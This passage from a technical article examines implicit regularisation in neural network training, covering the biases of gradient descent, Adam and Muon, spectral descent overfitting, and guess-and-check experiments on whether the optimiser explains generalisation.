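where g is the current gradient in β and b is the largest current coefficient. It stops any weight from changing by more than a fraction 1/(2D) in one step, so no weight crosses zero. The second condition limits η to a multiple of the loss divided by ‖g‖², which makes the Bregman divergence to a chosen exact fit fall at every step. (These are the conditions for non-negative coefficients, and the ones for coefficients of either sign are similar.) A constant step size satisfies both if

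η ≤ 1 / (2D² ‖X‖² B^(2−2/D) · max{2/n, 6.36/θ}).

Here ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the input matrix, B bounds the coefficients throughout training, and θ is any number between 0 and 2. For two weights per coefficient and data like those in their experiments, the step size limit is about 0.0001. Their standard step size was 0.005, and they note that training also converged at step sizes that violated the conditions.

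Under these conditions, gradient descent converges to the fit that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different start, and the bound on the difference is proportional to the largest step. The same holds with probability one for SGD, though the analysis covers only non-negative coefficients. (The printed bound for SGD contains an extra factor of η², but the proof gives a bound linear in η.) The change in the start penalises the coefficients that move most, so it does not itself promote sparsity.

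Their simulations used 20 examples and 100 coefficients, three of them non-zero. They calculated an upper bound on how far the final ℓ1 norm, weighted to account for the altered start, could exceed its minimum. The bound grew linearly with η, but changing α affected it so much that the influence of η seemed "almost negligible". Although the bound is not the actual error, it agrees with the two-coefficient example. Step size matters about as much as the initialisation scale only when the steps are close to the largest at which training converges.

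### Adam, Muon and the margin

Adam and Muon, two optimisers widely used for large models, transform the gradient before using it to update the weights. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Muon takes a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix, then sets all the non-zero singular values of that average to one.

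The theory for these methods concerns classification, where each label y is +1 or −1 and the network's prediction is the sign of its output f(x; θ). The usual losses, such as the logistic loss, approach zero only as the weights grow without limit. The weights therefore never settle at fixed values, but the direction of the weight vector can converge. This direction determines every prediction if the network is homogeneous of degree L, meaning that multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by c^L. The product parameterisation has degree 2.

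The margin measures how safely a network classifies its training data once the size of its weights no longer counts:

margin = the smallest value of yₖ f(xₖ; θ/‖θ‖) over the training examples.

The best direction for the weights depends on the norm. For a linear classifier with one training example, input (1, 2) with label +1, the best direction is (1, 2) under the Euclidean norm and (1, 1) if the norm is the largest absolute weight. The two resulting classifiers assign different labels to the input (1, −0.75).

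Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, identify the norm for each optimiser:

| Optimiser | Norm whose margin it favours |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Euclidean norm of all the weights |
| Signum (uses only the signs of the averaged slopes) | Largest absolute weight |
| Adam | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any weight matrix |

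In the product parameterisation, the largest Euclidean margin corresponds to the smallest ℓ1 norm of β. The largest margin in Adam's norm corresponds to making the largest coefficient of β as small as possible, which favours coefficients of equal size. For the single example above, the first rule gives the direction (0, 1) and the second gives (1, 1).

The theorem shows that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum margin, but other directions may satisfy them too, so it does not guarantee the largest margin. It assumes continuous time, a smooth network, a learning rate that decays at a suitable rate, and weights whose direction converges with a positive margin. Ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth, so they need a further assumption, which Gronich and Vardi's ReLU runs appeared to violate. The theorem also omits the small constant that Adam adds to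 its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi cite an earlier analysis in which this constant eventually dominates, and a simplified Adam then favours the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does.

In experiments on 2,048 MNIST images, networks with one hidden layer learned to separate even from odd digits. Over ten random seeds, gradient descent achieved the largest Euclidean margin. Signum and Adam achieved the largest margins in the norm they share, and Muon achieved the largest in its own norm. The pattern was the same for ReLU and for squared ReLU, which is smooth. The experiments show that the optimiser changes the solution, but not which solution predicts better on new data.

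### When spectral descent overfits

*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, September 2026) shows that the better choice of optimiser can depend on the geometry of the noise. Spectral gradient descent is an idealised version of Muon without momentum or mini-batches. In the paper's model, each input is a matrix, the sum of a signal shared by its class and a "shortcut", which is a random rank-one matrix specific to that example. Some training labels are wrong, and a linear classifier can fit them by memorising the shortcuts, which are useless for new inputs.

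Collapsed shortcuts all share one singular direction, while dispersed shortcuts have separate, nearly perpendicular directions. In a simulation with 100 examples and 45 per cent of labels flipped on average, spectral descent and gradient descent both fitted every training label after one step. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent ended with almost no test errors, while gradient descent stayed close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent did substantially better.

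Spectral descent gives every direction in its update the same weight. Collapsed shortcuts together occupy one direction, so they cannot outweigh the signal by being numerous. Dispersed shortcuts occupy 100 directions, and each gets full weight. Braun and colleagues prove formulas for the signal's weight late in training. For the simulation's settings, the leading terms of these formulas give a weight of 1, the maximum, with collapsed shortcuts and about 0.003 with dispersed ones.

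Even a weight that small can be useful, because the dispersed shortcuts mostly cancel out on a new input. Braun and colleagues prove that the limiting test error falls exponentially with the number of examples. The signal remains in the limiting direction because random shortcuts have tiny correlations with each other. If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular, the signal disappears from that direction and the classifier can only guess.

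They also show that a single step of spectral descent can fit all the training labels and generalise well, while further training makes the classifier worse. When the shortcuts are perpendicular, the first step gives the signal and every shortcut equal weight, provided correct labels are in the majority. The signal then pushes predictions for the mislabelled examples away from their given labels, so these examples have larger losses and more influence on later steps. Their influence stops the signal's weight from growing, while the shortcuts' weights keep increasing.

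## Does implicit regularisation explain why trained models generalise?

A model generalises if it predicts well on inputs that were not in its training set. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* reports a common belief that implicit regularisation is a key reason why over-parameterised networks do this. The argument behind the belief has four premises:

1. Many parameter settings fit the training data exactly, and some of them predict badly.
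2. Gradient descent does not choose among them evenly.
3. Its choice follows some measure of simplicity.
4. Real targets are simple by that measure.

If all four claims are true, gradient descent will tend to end at fits that predict well. Much of the evidence comes from classification, where an exact fit usually means only that the network labels every training example correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point, so training can continue.

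### Exact fits that predict badly

Nobody seriously disputes that some exact fits to the training data generalise badly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 parameters, on between 2 and 32 images from two classes. In slides on the paper, they report that the network can label every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong.

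Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, illustrate how few of the functions that fit a training set generalise well. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to separate even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are 2^100 ways to label the test images, and the networks are large enough to produce any of them while labelling the training set correctly. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 test images wrong. Only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong, yet the trained networks averaged 1.88 errors.

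A network of this kind can also fit images whose labels have been shuffled at random, with only moderately more computation. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that applies to new images, so the ability to fit the training data exactly can't by itself explain good predictions.

### What an even choice would be

Choosing uniformly among labellings would be useless for prediction, but choosing uniformly among weight settings favours some labellings because far more settings produce them. According to the volume hypothesis, the exact fits that predict well take up much more of weight space than those that predict badly. If so, gradient descent could find fits that generalise even if it had no bias towards them.

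The natural test, called guess and check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a draw fits the training data.

In plain linear regression, gradient descent and guess and check can produce the same distribution of solutions. Take the running example β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, with both coefficients starting as independent standard normal variables. Gradient descent moves β only along the direction (1, 2), so the component along the perpendicular direction (2, −1) keeps its random starting value. If guess and check samples from the same distribution with a very small error tolerance, it also fixes the component along (1, 2) and leaves the other one random. Both methods therefore produce the same spread of exact fits around (0.4, 0.8).

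Starting gradient descent at zero gives (0.4, 0.8) every time. If the target's coefficients are standard normal, this solution's average squared error is 1, compared with 2 for a random exact fit.

The product parameterisation β = u∘v also biases guess and check. If the weights are normal with standard deviation α, the probability density of each product falls roughly like e^(−|β|/α²), so guesses that fit the data tend to have a small ℓ1 norm, especially when α is small. Some of the bias towards sparse coefficients therefore exists before gradient descent begins.

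### Guessing compared with training

Chiang and colleagues drew each LeNet weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and tested the method on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The training sets had to be tiny because guessing between two labels at random would classify all 16 images correctly only once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 images once in 4.3 billion.

Chiang and colleagues found that networks with guessed weights generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD when both had similar training losses, measured after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better if the networks weren't grouped by loss, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses.

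Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 LeNet networks for each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess and check 82.8 per cent. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess and check stayed about the same and so made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

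The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number leaves the predicted labels unchanged. It does affect SGD, because large weights give large outputs, which make the loss tiny once every label is correct. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training practically stops with some images still close to the boundary between the classes. Peleg and Hein also started SGD at the standard scale from guessed networks that already labelled the training images correctly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case.

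Widening the network improved SGD but made little difference to guess and check. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing improves with width among networks with the same rescaled loss, but Peleg and Hein show that this depends on how the loss is rescaled. If the outputs are divided by their steepness with respect to the input, instead of by the size of the weights, accuracy at a given loss falls with width. Extra layers made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

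Mingard and colleagues found much closer agreement. They trained the digit network a million times with squared error and recorded how it labelled the 100 test images each time. The frequency of each labelling estimates the size of its basin of attraction. They compared these frequencies with a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide random network conditioned on the training data.

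The random networks had an average error of 1.61 per cent, slightly below SGD's 1.88 per cent. The two methods shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. A few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of each. The agreement extended to other tasks, including a dataset of ionosphere measurements with 301 training examples, where the average error was 4.59 per cent for Adam and 5.41 per cent for the Gaussian process.

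The two studies used different definitions of a fit, which may explain part of the disagreement. The Gaussian process in the digit experiment had to produce outputs close to +1 or −1 on the training images. Guess and check accepts any output with the correct sign, so it keeps many networks that only just classify the training images correctly. The studies also used different amounts of data, 10,000 images compared with 16. Peleg and Hein object that Mingard and colleagues' approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

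On the task with zeros and sevens, sampling evenly from the weights that fit the training data exactly gives 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for coin flips. The architecture therefore accounts for much of the success. SGD adds another 13.5 percentage points, so it does not sample evenly from these weights.

### Why a random exact fit can predict well

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data exactly generalises if a narrow teacher network could have produced the labels. In the main result, each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, just as a number stored in a computer can take only finitely many values.

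Let p be the probability that a random student network computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and check needs about 1/p guesses to find such a network, so it rarely considers many more candidates than that. A candidate that mislabels at least a fraction ε of new inputs has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N of labelling N training examples correctly. With enough examples, probably none of the bad candidates survives. The precise condition for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is

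N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε.

A wide student has a surprisingly large p. With one hidden layer and no biases, it can copy the teacher by matching some of its neurons to the teacher's and setting the output weights of the rest to zero. The incoming weights of those remaining neurons can then take any value, as in the earlier count of exact fits.

Suppose there are 10 inputs, 4 teacher neurons, 100 student neurons and 16 possible values for each weight. The student has 1,100 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 140 of them: 40 incoming weights and 100 output weights. So p is at least 16^(−140), and about 8,100 examples guarantee an error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent probability. A standard bound that counts every possible student requires about 61,000. The theory also implies that, for nearly all training sets of 10,000 examples, fewer than two in 100 million exact fits have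 an error of 5 per cent or more.

This result attributes generalisation to a bias of the architecture rather than of gradient descent, but it still requires the target to be simple, meaning that a small network can compute it. If no narrow teacher network exists, the guarantee weakens or disappears.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) extended the theory to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Exact copies of a small network then have zero volume in weight space, so the proof counts near-copies. In a near-copy, the copied weights can vary slightly, and negative biases switch off the spare neurons, so the weights leading out of those neurons are free to vary. The volume of near-copies depends on how sensitive the small network's output is to changes in its weights.

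Suppose a network of width w and depth d can approximate the target, and the large network has width W and depth D. Then the large network's predictions on new inputs fall outside a chosen tolerance at a rate at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so the bound grows more slowly with width than the number of weights does.

The theory also allows for m corrupted labels, which the network still has to fit. The bound then becomes W(wD + m)d/n. If 1 per cent of the labels are corrupted and W = 100, the corruption term is at least 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the bound doesn't limit the error rate. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that choosing exact fits at random is an unrealistic way to learn. They aim to isolate the part of generalisation that doesn't depend on the optimiser.

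### A case where guessing provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for wide matrix factorisations. As the factors grow wider, guess and check in low-rank matrix sensing becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data.

With a width of one, the product has rank one, and the observed entries can determine a missing entry. At large widths, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become nearly independent normal variables, so fitting some of them gives almost no information about the rest. Alexander and colleagues prove this for linear, tanh and other activations that change sign with their input. With normal weights, guess and check beats chance by at most order 1/√k at width k.

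Gradient descent from a small initialisation can still recover the matrix. An earlier theorem they cite guarantees this for two linear layers under the restricted isometry property. In their own experiments reconstructing 5 × 5 matrices of rank one from 15 measurements, gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations, while guess and check fell to chance.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee from Buzaglo and colleagues, because the number of examples they require grows with the student's width. In the example above, each extra student neuron adds about 55 examples to the requirement. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a theorem in which width grows while the amount of data stays fixed.

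It is harder to reconcile with Mingard and colleagues' experiments, in which very wide random networks predicted well. The inputs probably explain the difference. Two images of the same digit overlap, so a random network tends to give them similar outputs. In the matrix problem, each column corresponds to an input that shares nothing with the others, so a wide random network has no such tendency.

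Alexander and colleagues also fix the tolerance for a fit before increasing the width. They note that, for any given width, a strict enough tolerance might still make guess and check generalise. Their result therefore shows that gradient descent is sometimes necessary, but not how often this is true of practical networks.

### One ReLU neuron without an exact rule

Even if gradient descent is biased towards some solutions, that bias may have no simple description. With the product parameterisation, gradient flow minimises the hyperbolic entropy among all exact fits, but in Razin and Cohen's matrix example, every norm grows without limit. A single ReLU neuron presents a different difficulty.

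Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study a single neuron that computes ReLU(w·x) and is trained to minimise squared error. A function R(w) exactly describes which zero-error solution training reaches if, for every dataset, that solution has the smallest R. They prove that no explicit function of the weights can do this, apart from trivial ones such as a constant. If training reaches solution A on one dataset where B also has zero error, and reaches B on another where A also has zero error, then R(A) must equal R(B). A constant R meets every such requirement but doesn't predict which solution training will reach.

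An approximate description is still possible, and a short calculation shows why. Let z be any exact fit. Under gradient flow, half the squared distance from w to z changes at the rate

−Σₖ (w·xₖ − yₖ)(w·xₖ − z·xₖ),

where the sum covers the examples with w·xₖ > 0. If z·xₖ is positive, it equals yₖ, and the term is a square. If z·xₖ is zero or negative, yₖ is zero and both factors are positive. No term in the sum is negative, so the path never moves away from any exact fit. If it converges to an exact fit, the distance it has travelled is then at most twice the distance from the start to the nearest one, by the triangle inequality.

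With the product parameterisation, the Bregman divergence to every exact fit falls at the same rate, so training ends at the exact fit with the smallest divergence from the start. For the ReLU neuron, the rate for an exact fit z depends on z whenever z·xₖ is negative, so the path can approach some exact fits faster than others. This does not happen with leaky ReLU and other strictly increasing activations, because an exact fit then fixes every w·xₖ, as in linear regression. If training reaches an exact fit, it is the one nearest the start.

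Vardi and Shamir prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. The exception is balancedness, which is the difference between the squared norm of a neuron's incoming weights and its squared output weight. Gradient flow keeps this difference constant, just as it keeps uⱼ² − vⱼ² constant in the product parameterisation.

Dauber and colleagues (2020) studied whether such a rule is needed, using stochastic convex optimisation, where every example has a convex loss and SGD can use a fresh example at each step. SGD provably generalises in this setting, but they constructed problems in which no regulariser that is independent of the data distribution accounts for its success. A training method can therefore generalise even if nobody can express the solution it reaches as the minimum of a fixed function. Mingard and colleagues cite the work as a sign that implicit regularisation may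 be very hard to prove for SGD in general.

### High-dimensional data

The counterexample for the ReLU neuron uses three examples with three inputs each, so typical data might behave better. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) examines random data with many more inputs than examples, both for one ReLU neuron and for a pair of neurons where one output is added and the other subtracted.

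For n examples with d independent input features of equal variance, the distance between gradient descent's endpoint and the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm is of order √(n/d). The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², so 100 examples need at least a constant times 10,000 features. It also requires small initial weights that activate every neuron on every example. With random initial weights, a single neuron can start inactive on an example with a positive label and stay inactive, in which case training ends at a spurious minimum.

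The gap exists because an example can influence the weights and then become inactive. Suppose a neuron that can't produce a negative output has two training examples, input (1, 0) with label 1 and input (0, 1) with label −1. Its best output on the second example is zero, so the best solution with the smallest norm is w = (1, 0). If gradient descent starts at (0.01, 0.01) with η = 0.1, its first step moves the second weight to −0.091. The second example is then inactive, so that weight stops changing and training ends at (1, −0.091).

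The distance √(n/d) shrinks as d grows, but so does the least-norm fit. The inputs have length about √d and are nearly perpendicular, so fitting n labels of ordinary size takes a weight vector whose length is of order √(n/d). So although high dimension makes the least-norm rule a reasonable approximation, its error remains a fixed fraction of the fit's length if both signs are common among the labels. The error is zero when all the labels are positive.

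### When the target is not simple

Implicit regularisation can favour the wrong solution even when we know exactly which solution it favours. For the running example with the product parameterisation, the table shows how far gradient flow's endpoint is from each of three targets that could have produced the data.

| Initialisation scale α | Target (0, 1) | Target (0.4, 0.8) | Target (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
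| very large | 0.447 | 0 | 1.789 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.024 | 1.812 |
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.370 | 2.159 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.439 | 2.228 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0.447 | 2.236 |

For the dense target (0.4, 0.8), gradient descent from a tiny initialisation reaches nearly (0, 1), an error of about 0.45, while a large initialisation recovers the target almost exactly. For the sparse targets, a small initialisation reduces the error when the target is (0, 1) but increases it when the target is (2, 0).

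Preferring some exact fits over others amounts to an assumption about the target. For the standard normal coefficients considered above, choosing the sparse fit (0, 1) gives an average squared error of 1.2, compared with 1 for (0.4, 0.8). Preferring sparse fits lowers the average error only if sparse targets are common enough.

Depth can also make guess and check better or worse. Alexander and colleagues prove that it improves with depth when the target matrix has rank one, the activation is linear, and the weights are rescaled so that their product has norm one. The probability of a poor fit falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is now the depth, because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one. This tendency would hurt if the target had several equally large singular values. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, extra depth made guess and check worse.

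To test whether real targets are simple, researchers need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how well training worked. Otherwise, they could call any target simple after a network had learned it. Mingard and colleagues use the fraction of test images that have a nearby point with a different label. On MNIST, labellings with a low fraction tended to have fewer errors and a higher probability under random weights. This is direct evidence that digit recognition suits the architecture, though it comes from only 100 test images at a time.

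Peleg and Hein provide evidence that SGD does not always find weights that generalise well, even when they exist. Their narrowest networks reached much higher test accuracy when trained on 400 images than on the smaller training sets. These networks therefore had weights that predict well, but SGD did not find them when it had only a few images.

### The version that survives

Gradient descent's own preference does not fully explain generalisation, but the method used to find an exact fit does matter. Random exact fits can already predict well, and no exact rule of the required kind describes gradient descent's preference even for one ReLU neuron. However, guess and check fails on wide matrix factorisations and does clearly worse than well-initialised SGD on small sets of digits.

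Implicit regularisation means that the parameterisation, starting weights and optimiser together favour some exact fits over others, which improves predictions when the target resembles the favoured fits. For sparse regression and low-rank matrix sensing, theorems prove both the preference and its benefit under stated conditions on the target and the measurements. For neural networks on real data, experiments show that the choice of fit affects accuracy, but the theory is incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats implicit regularisation as one of several mechanisms and argues that no single classical framework explains deep learning's success.

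A full explanation of why a practical network generalises would have to specify the measure of simplicity before training and show that the task's target scores well on it. It would also have to predict what happens on targets that score badly, as the ℓ1 theory does for (0.4, 0.8).
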